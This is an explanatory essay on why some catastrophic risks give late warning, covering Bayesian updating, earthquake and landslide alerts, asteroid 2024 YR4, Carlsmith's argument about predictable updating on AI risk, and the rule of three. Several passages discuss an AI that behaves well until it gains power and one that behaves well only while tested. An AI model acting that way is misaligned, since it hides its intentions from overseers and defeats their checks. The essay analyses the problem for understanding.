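# Why some catastrophic risks give little advance warning: late evidence, the King Lear problem and the value of early signs

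## What it means for a risk to give little warning

A risk gives little warning when the evidence that harm is coming arrives too late for people to do much about it. Car crashes are a common example. A driver setting out in the morning reasonably thinks a crash that day is very unlikely, and still thinks so at every junction. Then a lorry swings across the lane, and within a second the driver thinks a crash is almost certain. A moment later, the car either hits the lorry or narrowly misses it.

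The subject belongs partly to epistemology, the study of what a person has reason to believe given the evidence, and partly to decision theory, the study of what a person has reason to do. Seismologists, reliability engineers and the people who run landslide alarms work on the same problem, but each use their own terms.

The crash comparison comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), an essay on how a person's worry about artificial intelligence ought to change as the technology improves. Most of the essay argues for worrying early. Carlsmith noticed that his own fear rose when he encountered new AI systems, although he had expected systems of roughly that kind, and he argues that people who can foresee such evidence should take it into account now. He also thinks people should usually expect later evidence to move them towards the truth, so someone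 who considers a danger unreal should expect to grow calmer over the years. Car accidents are an exception because the truth about the future mostly does "fail to leak backwards into the past", and people rarely spend much time highly confident that they are about to crash.

Carlsmith grants that some dangers from AI are like this and will look fairly fine right up until they are not. He includes what Holden Karnofsky calls "King Lear problems" in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, on Cold Takes. In these cases, it is hard to learn how an agent will behave when it holds power over you while you still hold power over it. But Carlsmith expects clues about other parts of the danger and wants people to dig for them. He is also impatient with worriers who would count early bad signs in their favour but dismiss the absence of such signs. He therefore treats the crash as a limit on his argument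 and does not claim that AI risk as a whole works that way.

### Credence and evidence

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The standard rule for responding to new evidence is conditionalization, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes. The person drops to zero their credence in every possibility that the evidence excludes, then scales up the remaining credences by a common factor until they sum to 1 again. If the evidence was very surprising, most of the person's credence was in possibilities that are now excluded, so the remaining credences grow by a large factor, which is roughly what happens in the driver's jump.

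Bayes's rule puts numbers on it, and the numbers are easiest to handle as odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if the danger is real than if it is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains that, for a medical test, this is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. A test that detects 90% of sick people and wrongly flags 9% of healthy people has a likelihood ratio of 10.

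Suppose, using invented figures, that the driver's credence in a collision within the next few seconds is ordinarily about one in a million. An oncoming car then drifts over the centre line. If drivers see this before half of all collisions, but in only one in 100,000 of the moments that end harmlessly, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.00001, or 50,000. The odds of a collision rise from 1:1,000,000 to 1:20, a credence of just under 5%. Half a second later, the car has still not swerved back. If this is 100 times more probable when a collision is on its way, the odds become 5:1 and the credence about 83%.

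The driver made no mistake. One in a million was a sensible credence, and so was 83% shortly afterwards. The driver's observations earlier in the day (a dry road, traffic keeping to its lanes) were about as probable on a day with a crash ahead as on a day without one. Their likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, so they barely changed the odds.

### A known rate and a particular event

The driver also knows, or could look up, how often people crash. Someone can easily know this without knowing that a crash is about to happen, and vice versa.

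Engineers express the first kind with a hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that the harm happens now, given that it has not happened yet. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, from the handbook of the American standards agency, compares it to a speedometer reading, which holds for this instant and may be different the next. The formula, as IEEE's *Hazard Function* gives it, is

h(t) = f(t) / [1 − F(t)]

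where f(t) is the probability density of failure at time t and F(t) is the probability that failure has come by then. The bottom line, 1 − F(t), is the share of cases still intact. Things that have already failed drop out of the sum.

NIST gives an example of car fuel pumps whose lifetimes follow a Weibull distribution, a curve engineers often use for parts that wear out, with a shape parameter of 1.5 and a scale of 8,000 hours. At 800 hours of use a year, about 30% of the pumps fail within five years, a large risk that the manufacturer knows well. But under the same distribution, a pump still running after five years has a hazard rate of roughly 0.00013 per hour, which means a chance of about 1 in 7,500 that it fails in its next hour of use. Its owner has a serious long-run problem but almost no reason to expect trouble on a given morning.

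Earthquakes show the same gap, with more at stake. The United States Geological Survey (USGS) explains that scientists estimate the long-run probability of earthquakes from the history of large ones in an area and the rate at which strain accumulates in the rock. A region with four earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more in 200 years of records has averaged one every fifty years. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of at least one in the next thirty years is about 45%, and the chance of one tomorrow is about 1 in 18,000. A city in that region should have strict building codes, but its residents have little reason to sleep outdoors on any given night.

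Residents would like a prediction, which has to state an earthquake's date and time, place and magnitude. According to USGS's *Can you predict earthquakes?*, nobody has ever predicted a major earthquake, and the agency does not expect to learn how in the foreseeable future. It instead focuses on long-term measures such as safer structures, which require knowing only how often earthquakes occur.

So people can know the rate of a risk well and still have no notice of a particular event. After a crash, someone will often say that nobody could have seen it coming. That may be true of the lorry involved, but people did know that crashes happen, which is why the car had seat belts. Karnofsky observes that steering faults will probably show up when drivers try a car on quiet roads, but a driver who has tested the steering and found it sound still has no notice of the lorry.

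To get warning of a particular event, rather than just a rate, people usually look for a precursor, an observable change that tends to come before a harm and is produced by the same process. For earthquakes, popular candidates include swarms of small tremors, radon in local water and odd animal behaviour. USGS objects, in effect, to their likelihood ratios, because most of these signs often occur with no earthquake after them and most earthquakes have no precursor. Small tremors and restless animals once led to a forecast in China, and many people slept outside and survived the earthquake that followed. The next large earthquake there came without precursors, and thousands died.

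### Lead time and response time

A risk gives little warning when its lead time is shorter than the response time. Lead time is the time between the first evidence strong enough to justify acting and the harm itself. Response time is how long effective protective action takes. Evidence that leaves enough time for that action is a usable warning, so whether evidence is "late" depends on what someone needs to do with it.

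On this definition the same event can give ample warning to one person and none to another. Earthquake early warning is a clear example. It detects earthquakes that have already started rather than predicting them. The nearest stations register the fastest waves, software estimates how strong the slower, more damaging waves will be, and a radio signal carries the warning ahead of them. In the magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Japan in March 2011, people on the east coast had up to 15 seconds, according to a USGS (2020) summary of work by its seismologist David Wald. Tokyo, farther away, would have had up to a minute but for technical limits in the system.

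Wald estimates that within about 25 kilometres of the epicentre, no alert can arrive before the shaking. Once an alert arrives, people take about five seconds on average to react. Wald applied these delays to the 1994 earthquake in Northridge, California, which killed several dozen people, and found that only the most lightly shaken areas would have had a warning in time to act. Delivery can take even longer. USGS's *What if the ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System Had Been Operating*, a thought experiment about the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake, estimates that alerts take anywhere from a few seconds to tens of seconds to reach mobile phones.

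Response times can also differ in the same place. A commuter train in the San Francisco Bay Area needs about ten seconds to slow from 70 to 40 miles an hour. If an earthquake alert comes eight seconds before the shaking, a person on the platform who reacts in five seconds has enough warning, but the train driver doesn't have time to slow to 40.

The definition of lead time leaves people to choose what evidence is "strong enough to justify acting". In PreventionWeb's *Early earthquake warning! New study examines safety potentials and limits*, the USGS seismologist Elizabeth Cochran explains that San Francisco could get about 48 seconds of warning if its residents accept alerts while the expected shaking is still weak. For the same earthquake, they would get 8 seconds if they want an alert only once very strong shaking looks likely. The longer lead time brings more false alarms, meaning warnings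 that no harm would have followed even if nobody had acted.

Warning times for landslides range from minutes to days. *Quantifying the effectiveness of early warning systems for natural hazards* (Sättele, Bründl and Straub, 2015) describes two Swiss systems. In the Illgraben catchment, ground sensors and radar detect a debris flow, a fast slurry of mud and rock, when it is already moving down the channel, which gives a lead time of 5 to 15 minutes. That may well be enough for a walker to climb out of the riverbed, but it is too short to move a building. At Preonzo, an unstable slope above factories and a road moved faster and faster before it failed. This precursor gave decision-makers several days' warning, and one day's notice was enough for an evacuation.

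Even so, the forecasting at Preonzo was only partly successful. On 6 May 2012 the data from most sensors pointed to a collapse the next day. Officials evacuated on 7 May, but the slope held. On 14 May the data from ten of the twelve sensors again pointed to a collapse the next day, and this time about 300,000 cubic metres of rock came down. The first evacuation was a false alarm about the day of the collapse, but officials were right that the slope would fail. Waiting for a better forecast also had a drawback, because the moving rock was destroying the sensors. Sättele and colleagues estimate that each sensor had a 40% chance of having failed by the day before the collapse.

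The definition also covers slow dangers. For example, ten years' notice of a flood is little warning if the only adequate sea wall takes twenty years to build.

### Why the evidence comes late

Some harms have causes that form only at the last moment. If a lorry crosses the centre line because its driver glances at a phone, no instrument could have detected that cause at breakfast, because the glance had not happened yet. Other harms build up unseen for a long time as a system approaches a threshold, a level of some condition beyond which the system shifts to a different state, often abruptly. Sometimes an agent knows what is coming and hides the signs, because people who saw them would step in.

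These causes call for different remedies. Closer observation can give earlier warning of a hidden build-up, if there is something to measure and someone thinks to measure it. It can't warn a driver at breakfast of a crash later that day. Observation may even mislead when an agent hides its intentions, since the agent can learn what the observers look at and behave well there.

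## How a rational credence moves when the evidence comes late

The driver was reasonable to have a low credence in a crash that morning and to be nearly certain of one a second before it happened. If the morning credence was right, it already allowed for the fact that evidence of a crash tends to come at the last moment, so that fact was no reason for the driver to worry more in the morning.

### The expectation rule

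A person's credence today should equal the expected value of their credence tomorrow, which is the average of the credences they might then hold, weighted by how likely they think they are to hold each one.

To see why, suppose that tomorrow will bring exactly one of several observations, e₁, e₂ and so on. Today's credence in a danger then splits into parts:

P(danger) = P(e₁) × P(danger | e₁) + P(e₂) × P(danger | e₂) + …

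Here P(danger | e₁) is the credence in the danger on the supposition that e₁ occurs. Someone who updates by conditionalization will hold that credence after seeing e₁. So each term on the right is the chance of an observation multiplied by the credence that will follow it, and the sum is the expected value of tomorrow's credence. A quantity whose expected future value equals its present value is called a martingale. The same reasoning applies to the credence held next week, or just before a crash.

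The rule assumes that the future change of mind will be a sound response to evidence. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying who knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will shoot up once they are on board. Knowing this gives them no reason to raise their estimate now.

### Updates in a predictable direction

As Carlsmith explains, you can predict which way your credence will probably move without breaking the rule, though some people think the rule forbids this. Suppose you are 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, and you are about to open the newspaper that reports the result. You should be 99% sure that your credence is about to rise to 100%. But you can't raise it in advance, because the 1% chance that it will fall to zero balances the 99% chance that it will rise by one point.

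The same thing can happen with a danger that probably isn't real. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with an example about a boat on a river. You think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will tell you so. If there is a waterfall, you think it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you. Your credence in dying is therefore 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%. In a mile's time you will probably have passed no sign, and your credence will be 10%. The average still comes out right:

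0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 0% = 8%

So you can be 80% sure that you are about to become more worried about something you think probably won't happen. This seems at odds with Carlsmith's view that later evidence should usually move people towards the truth. Of 100 such boats, eight carry people who will die, and their credence rises to 10%. Of the 92 boats whose passengers will survive, 72 pass no sign, so their passengers' credence also rises to 10%, while on the other 20 it drops to zero. Most survivors have moved away from the truth, but their average credence has fallen slightly, from 8% to about 7.8%. Whatever the evidence, a rational person's average credence across the cases where a danger is unreal never rises, even though it may rise in most of those cases.

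Grace's second example is a car trip. You plan to leave at 3 pm, but there is a 10% chance that the trip will be cancelled. If you go, the risk of a crash is 1 in 10,000. In the morning, your credence in a crash that day should be 0.9 × 0.01%, or 0.009%. It rises slightly as the hours pass without a cancellation, and reaches 0.01% when you set off. It then falls as you drive, because less of the trip remains. If the risk is spread evenly along the route, your credence at the halfway point is about 0.005%. If a crash begins, your credence jumps to nearly 100%.

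The slow fall in your credence and the possible jump balance each other. During the first half of the drive, there is a 1 in 20,000 chance that your credence jumps to nearly 1. Otherwise, it drifts down to about 1 in 20,000. The average of these outcomes, weighted by their chances, is 1 in 10,000, your starting credence. The morning's 0.009% is the chance of the jump multiplied by its size. Knowing that the evidence will come late is no reason to raise that figure.

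### How far a low credence can climb

The expectation rule also limits how often a low credence can become a high one. Let p be your credence now and y some higher level, and let r be the probability that your credence ever reaches y. Imagine that you stop updating at the first moment it does. In those cases you stop at y or above. In all other cases you end at zero or above, since no credence is negative. Your average final credence is therefore at least r × y, and by the expectation rule that average is p. So

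r × y ≤ p, which means r ≤ p / y

Someone with a credence of 1% should therefore think they have at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 2%, at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%, and at most a 2% chance of ever reaching 50%. In Carlsmith's general form, the chance that a credence will ever grow x-fold is at most 1/x. The same bound applies to growing optimism, so a person who is 99.99% sure of disaster should think they have at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

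For very small credences the bound is severe. Carlsmith applies it to a figure from the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at one in five million. Anyone who holds that credence should see at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever meeting evidence that takes them to 0.2%. If a new AI system would be enough to make them feel "at least 1%" worried, they must have thought such a system almost impossible. Someone who had expected the system all along can't use it to explain the change. (Thorstad has since called the figure too generous, and doubts that estimating the risk this way makes good methodological sense.)

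A rational credence can therefore jump from low to near certainty, if such jumps are rare enough. If a driver's credence is 0.009% in the morning, the chance that it reaches 50% that day can be at most about 1 in 5,600.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019) point out in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that a rational person's credence goes from 5% to 100% at most one time in twenty. If one such move is all you have seen of someone's beliefs, you can reject at the 95% confidence level the hypothesis that they update rationally. This test is fair only if you chose the person beforehand. A driver whose credence in a crash went from 0.01% to certainty would fail it, but if you pick drivers because they have just crashed, you will find only people whose credence jumped, however well they reason. Among 10,000 drivers who set out on the same trip, about one should see their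 credence jump this way.

### How much belief moves, and when

Augenblick and Rabin also show that, on average, the movement in a rational person's credence over any period equals the fall in their uncertainty. They measure movement by adding up the squares of the changes in credence, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), where p is the credence. Uncertainty is therefore largest at 50% and zero when the person is sure either way.

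The proof takes a few lines. Write q for tomorrow's credence and E for an expected value. By the expectation rule, E[q] = p. So the expected squared change is

E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − 2p × E[q] + p² = E[q²] − p²

and the expected fall in uncertainty is

p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = p − p² − p + E[q²] = E[q²] − p²

At each step, the expected squared change in credence equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Uncertainty starts at p(1 − p), where p is the initial credence, and falls to zero once the truth is known. The expected sum of the squared changes is therefore p(1 − p), whatever the evidence is and whenever it comes.

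Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two fair coins, tossed one after the other, and a person's credence that both will land heads. The credence starts at 25%, so the expected movement should be 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/16. If the first coin lands heads, the credence rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or zero, and the movement is 5/16. If the first coin lands tails, the credence drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. Each outcome happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16.

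Late evidence leaves this total unchanged but moves almost all of it to the end. In the car trip, the total is about 0.00009. Learning whether the trip will go ahead contributes roughly a hundred-thousandth of that, and the quiet miles contribute very little. More than 99.9% comes from the jump. If every crash instead came from a brake fault that a garage could find at noon, the driver's morning credence and total expected movement would be the same, but nearly all the movement would happen at noon, with three hours left to fix the brakes.

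On the river the total is 0.08 × 0.92, or 0.0736. Passing the place where the sign might stand accounts for 0.0016, or about 2%. The other 98% comes at the waterfall, unless, as Carlsmith notes, people in the boat can hear from a distance whether the waterfall is big. After a mile of river, the passengers feel they have learned something important, but they still know almost nothing about whether they will die.

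These totals are averages over all possible histories, and the total for a single history can be very different. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe, and who has a tiny chance of making one on each of very many days. If he starts with a 50% chance of winning and does win, an observer's credence in his victory will have risen from 50% to 100% in steps so small that their squares add up to almost zero. So a small total in one history doesn't by itself show that a person reasoned badly.

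People depart from the rule in a way that probably matters here. Augenblick and Rabin checked the forecasts that more than three thousand people made about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved about 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, used an experiment and data from betting and financial markets, and found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If the same is true of hazards, people facing a danger with late evidence will worry too much about weak signs while things are quiet, and then change their minds too little when strong evidence arrives.

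### An asteroid that looked worse before it looked safe

In early 2025 the published probability of an asteroid impact rose several times and then collapsed, as in the river example. A telescope in Chile had detected the asteroid 2024 YR4, which was big enough to devastate a local region, on 27 December 2024. The first calculations gave it a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. By late January the chance had passed 1%, and the International Asteroid Warning Network issued its first official notice of a possible impact (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*).

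NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports how the estimated chance of impact then changed. It rose to 2.3%, and by 18 February it had reached 3.1%, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. It fell to 1.5% the next day, to 0.28% after one more night of observations, and to 0.004% within days.

While the estimated probability of impact was still climbing, the statistician Lumley explained why in *Low-flying rocks* (2025). Astronomers knew only roughly where the asteroid would be in 2032, so he suggested picturing a cloud of possible positions with Earth as a small target inside it. Each new measurement shrinks the cloud, so the probability rises while Earth is still inside, because Earth takes up a larger share of the cloud, and drops to zero if Earth ends up outside. Lumley connected this to the expectation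 rule: the average forecast has to stay constant, so as more of the possible forecasts fall to zero, the rest must rise.

In a simplified version, the asteroid's possible positions form a line 100 Earth-widths long, and it is equally likely to be anywhere on it, so the chance of a hit is 1%. A new measurement rules out a tenth of the line. There is a 90% chance that Earth lies on the part that is left, which raises the estimate to 1.11%, and a 10% chance that it doesn't, which lowers the estimate to zero. A rise is nine times as likely as a fall, although the average is still 1%. If each measurement rules out a tenth of the remaining line, the estimate passes 3% after the eleventh, and the chance that Earth is still on the line by then is 31%, the most that the p/y bound allows.

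This explains how the European Space Agency (ESA) could have an estimate of 1.8% on 6 February and also forecast that it would first rise and then fall if the asteroid behaved like earlier ones. The two were consistent as long as ESA was not too confident about how far the estimate would rise. It later peaked at 2.8%. Under the bound, anyone whose estimate was 1.8% could have been at most about 64% sure that it would reach that level.

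The rise had no tendency to continue. If the 3.1% estimate was sound, there was a 3.1% chance of an impact and a 96.9% chance that the estimate would end at zero. People who saw it climb from 1% to 3% and expected it to keep climbing overlooked that NASA's latest figure already took all the earlier observations into account.

The asteroid also shows how little a credence may move when the danger turns out not to be real. From the 2.3% estimate onwards, the expected movement was 0.023 × 0.977, or about 0.022, but the squared changes between NASA's published figures add up to only about 0.0005. Most of the expected movement came from the unlikely cases in which the estimate would have climbed to 100%.

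The evidence about asteroid 2024 YR4 came almost eight years before the possible impact, because orbits are regular enough for a measurement made in 2025 to determine where an asteroid will be in 2032. It came unevenly because astronomers could measure the asteroid only when their telescopes could see it. As the chance of hitting Earth fell, the chance of hitting the Moon rose from 0.8% in mid-February to about 4% by the time the asteroid faded from view that spring, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026). The figure stayed there until February 2026, when astronomers observed the asteroid again with the James Webb Space Telescope. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) puts its closest distance to the Moon at about 22,900 kilometres, give or take 800, which reduced the probability of a lunar impact to zero as well.

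### Counting evidence before it arrives

The expectation rule applies to people who plan to worry about a risk later. If they expect to see alarming evidence, and know that it will raise their credence, then their credence today should already include part of that increase.

Carlsmith makes the point with an AI example. He was writing in 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, and used "GPT-6" as a name for a model still some way off. Suppose that you are 80% sure GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, you will think there is a 50% chance of an AI catastrophe, and if it isn't, you will think there is a 10% chance. Your credence in catastrophe today should then be

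0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

But if someone asks you how likely a catastrophe is, you may answer 10% on gut feeling, because you haven't yet seen anything frightening. Or you may calculate your answer by abstract reasoning alone, and guess that seeing a frighteningly capable model would raise your estimate only to 20%. That gives 18%, which is still far too low if seeing the model would in fact raise it to 50%.

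A bet exposes the inconsistency. Carlsmith imagines someone offering you $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, assuming the money could be collected. The sale will go through only if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart. You agree, because you think the ticket would be worth $20 in that case. GPT-6 does turn out to be scary smart, you are frightened, and your credence in catastrophe rises to 50%. The ticket is now worth $50 to you, but you have to sell it for $30. If the buyer then offered to sell it back for $45, you would accept, and you would have lost $15 whether or not a catastrophe ever happened.

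Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he published a report that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI systems by then at 65%. Together these figures imply that, once such systems existed, he would be about 92% confident that there would be no catastrophe. When he pictured facing machines that were much better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he realised he would be much more afraid than that. He soon more than doubled his estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

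Fear felt close to a danger may be a poor guide, as it is for a nervous flyer, and Carlsmith accepts that whether to trust it is a judgment call. He generally trusts his later self more, because that person will have seen how things went. He applies this to reassurance as well as fear, so if he expects that seeing an advanced system would reassure him, he should be calmer now.

The same reasoning applies to people who say they are waiting for respectable evidence. Suppose someone puts the danger below one in a thousand because no leading scientific journal has published the case for it. They think there is a 10% chance that one will within a few years, and they would raise their estimate above 1% if that happened. Since 10% of 1% is one in a thousand, their present estimate is too low given their other beliefs.

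None of this helps a driver foresee a particular crash, but it matters to anyone who believes that a danger will show no signs until the end. They can't set their credence near zero and plan to raise it when signs appear, because by their own account the signs will appear too late. They have to estimate the danger's probability now, from what they know about its causes or about similar cases.

### When nothing happens

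People who fear such a danger sometimes argue that they can stay just as confident no matter how long things remain quiet. Carlsmith suspects that some people who worry about AI want evidence to be able to raise their concern but not lower it. He recalls overhearing one of them say in 2018 that he would accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort".

Under the expectation rule, if seeing a warning sign would raise your credence in the danger, not seeing it must lower that credence. Your present credence is the average of what it would be if you saw the sign and what it would be if you didn't. If one of these is above the average, the other must be below it.

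A lack of warning signs is evidence against a danger, but people who worry about the danger can reasonably argue that this evidence is weak. Suppose your credence in a danger is 20%. If the danger is real, there is a 30% chance of a warning sign in the next five years, and if it isn't, there is a 10% chance of a similar-looking sign anyway. Seeing a sign would raise your credence to 43%, while five years without one would lower it to only 16%. You should make either update when the evidence calls for it, but the second is smaller because you didn't much expect a sign in the first place.

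Quiet can be weaker evidence still. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander considers the fear that sending new kinds of weapons to Ukraine will provoke Russia into using a nuclear one. He takes two theories that start out equally likely. On the first, each new kind of weapon carries a 2% risk of a nuclear response, and on the second it carries none. After three new weapons and no nuclear response, the first theory has dropped only from 50% to 48.5%. (What much longer safe records show is the subject of the next section.)

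Silence is neutral evidence only if it is equally likely whether or not the danger is real. For example, Micheli and colleagues report that astronomers got no new observations of the asteroid 2024 YR4 for about a week around the full moon in February 2025, because the sky was too bright. The moonlight would have prevented observations whether or not the asteroid was on course for Earth, so the gap was no reason to think an impact less likely.

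An AI system that behaves well because it lacks the power to do anything else could be a similar case. If a treacherous system and a trustworthy one would both behave perfectly until they gained power, good behaviour before then has a likelihood ratio of 1. But if good behaviour is equally likely from either system, so is bad behaviour, since the two probabilities add up to 1 for each system. Bad behaviour as a whole is then no evidence of treachery either. Someone worried about treachery could say that some kinds of bad behaviour are evidence for it, but they would have to accept that other kinds are evidence against it. They can't call years of good behaviour uninformative and then treat the first alarming incident, whatever its kind, as proof of treachery.

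Sometimes a lack of news should make people more worried. If the boat goes a mile down the river without passing the sign that says there is no waterfall, the passengers know that there is one ahead. Carlsmith thinks that some reasonable views about AI work this way. Someone may think that very advanced AI will probably arrive in the coming decades, with a small risk of disaster if it does. As the years pass without the field stalling, that person should expect to grow more worried, even if they think things will probably turn out well. But the increase is limited, and on the river the passengers' estimate of the risk rises only from 8% to 10%. A passenger who sees no sign and jumps to 50% has either noticed something else about the river or didn't believe the earlier figures.

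The same rule applies to sceptics. Carlsmith lists some developments that people who doubt the danger from AI might expect to see, such as a slump in progress, better tools for understanding how models work, or an absence of deception by models. If a sceptic would find these reassuring, each one that fails to appear should make the sceptic somewhat less sceptical. He asks sceptics whether they expect to grow calmer over the years, as their low credences imply, or privately expect to grow more afraid.

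### What rough numbers can bear

These results all concern an ideal reasoner with a probability for every claim and every possible piece of evidence. People don't have all of these probabilities, and Carlsmith warns against using the arithmetic as though they did.

He illustrates this with an imaginary conversation in which someone demands your probability that the next president will be a potato. Under pressure you say one in 10⁵⁰, and when your questioner scoffs, you change it to one in 10⁴⁰. Your credence has gone up by a factor of ten billion. By the p/y bound, you should have been almost certain that this would never happen, so your questioner calls you irrational. But you had never worked out a credence of one in 10⁵⁰ and were only looking for a way to say "no".

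Very small probabilities are especially fragile in this way, and people use them for dangers with late evidence. A driver can base an estimate of 1 in 10,000 on a count of real crashes, but someone who says one in five million about an event that has never happened has no such count and could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred without noticing. The p/y bound still applies to the number they gave, but a breach of it may mean only that the number described their belief poorly.

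Credences also fluctuate from day to day. Carlsmith reports that on some days he can't see how AI could go well, and on others he can hardly remember why he was worried. An ideal reasoner's credence could swing widely too, provided the swings averaged out. Grace suggested to him that people may be able to hold only part of their evidence in mind at a time, so their answer depends on which part comes to mind that day. If so, their credence can change from one day to the next without their learning anything new. But if you know you will often wake up thinking 50%, you still have reason to be wary of saying 1%.

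The worst misuse of the arithmetic would be to keep a new estimate low because the old one was low. Suppose that a person who once put a risk at one in five million now sees good reason to say 20%. They might settle for something much lower because so large a rise should almost never happen. Carlsmith thinks that they should first consider whether the old estimate was far too low. He treats his own move from 5% to more than 10% that way. By the bound, he should have thought in 2021 that such a rise was less than 50% likely. He may have seen enough worrying evidence since then to justify it, but he is content to say "oops" and admit that he was wrong.

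## What a long record without harm shows

Three safe steps, as with the weapons sent to Ukraine, barely lower a credence, but some safe records run to thousands of days. The best-known warning about such records comes from Russell (1912), who discussed the habit of expecting whatever has happened before to happen again in *The Problems of Philosophy*. In his example, a man feeds a chicken every day of its life, and it comes to expect food when it sees him. One day he wrings its neck instead. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, retold the story in *The Black Swan* (2007) with a turkey that a butcher feeds for 1,000 days and kills just before Thanksgiving. Taleb added that the turkey feels safest on the last day, when it is in the most danger.

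The turkey wrongly expects to stay safe because its record comes from conditions that are about to change. Its thousand feedings show how people treat a growing bird, and it has no observations of how they treat a fat one. Someone keeping a pet and someone fattening a turkey to eat would both bring food every morning, so each feeding has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely helps the turkey tell them apart. The turkey's hazard rate, its risk of being killed on a given day, is near zero for 1,000 days and then jumps, and no average over those days could reveal the jump.

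Most safe records are better than the turkey's. People trust bridges and surgeons partly because of their records, and they are right to.

### The rule of three

Suppose that something has happened n times without harm, and that each time there was the same unknown chance p of harm, independently of the other times. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how large p could be before a clean record becomes a 1-in-20 surprise, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

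n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for p when no events have occurred.

If a surgeon has performed an operation 1,000 times without a death, the rule puts the upper bound on the death rate at 0.3%, or 1 in 333 (the exact figure is 0.299%). A surgeon with a death rate of 1 in 100 would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of such a record, so the record all but rules that rate out. It is much less useful for telling small risks apart. A surgeon with a death rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a 37% chance of a clean record, and one with a rate of 1 in a million would almost certainly have one. The record therefore favors the lower rate by a likelihood ratio of less than 3, although one risk is a thousand times the other.

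The record also gives little assurance about the next thousand patients. If the true death rate is at the upper bound, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them will die. Someone who began by treating every possible death rate as equally likely would now put the chance of at least one death at about 50%. Other starting beliefs give other answers, because the rule only describes how surprising the record would be at each rate.

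The rule depends on three assumptions. First, the trials have to be independent. A thousand houses on one flood plain that all stay dry for a year are closer to one trial than to a thousand, since a single flood would reach them all. Second, the conditions have to stay the same. Applied to the turkey, the rule would have given a chance of death below 0.3% on the morning it was killed. An agent that behaves well only while being tested would break this assumption too. Third, any harm has to be visible in the record. If doctors give 1,000 people a new drug and follow them for a year, they learn almost nothing about a cancer that takes ten years to appear.

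### Close calls counted as successes

The rule of three counts each trial only as harm or no harm, so a flight that lands with a damaged part counts the same as a flawless one. People often judge outcomes this way too. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission whose decisions led to a success, a failure, or a near miss, in which only luck saved the mission. Participants rated the manager in the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed.

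In another experiment, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive on when a storm might damage its wheels. All of them saw data on wheel failures, and all but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Those who read it chose the riskier option more often. Dillon and Tinsley attribute this to the situation feeling less dangerous to them, and distinguish that feeling from the statistical risk people calculate. A player who distrusted the failure data could reasonably take an earlier near miss as some evidence that the data were wrong. But if the data were sound, the near miss was luck and gave no reason to drive on.

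A near miss can be strong evidence of danger. Suppose, using invented figures, that a seal is either sound or badly designed. A sound seal leaks on 1 flight in 100, a bad one leaks on 1 flight in 5, and a tenth of leaks from either destroy the craft. A leak followed by a safe landing is then 20 times as probable if the design is bad, which should greatly increase the engineers' worry. If they record only that the same flight landed safely, they will worry slightly less than before, because a safe landing is about 0.98 times as probable with a bad design as with a sound one.

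In studies of floods and hurricanes described in Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, both risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss. But the effect depends on how people interpret the event. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) used scenarios that included a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen became complacent, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to protect themselves.

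Managers can influence whether their staff recognise near misses. The trade magazine Design World reports a study of faults on unmanned NASA missions between 1989 and 2010, which found that NASA was more likely to recognise near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. This evidence comes from real missions, but safety-minded leaders may have differed from others in ways the researchers could not measure.

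### The O-rings before Challenger

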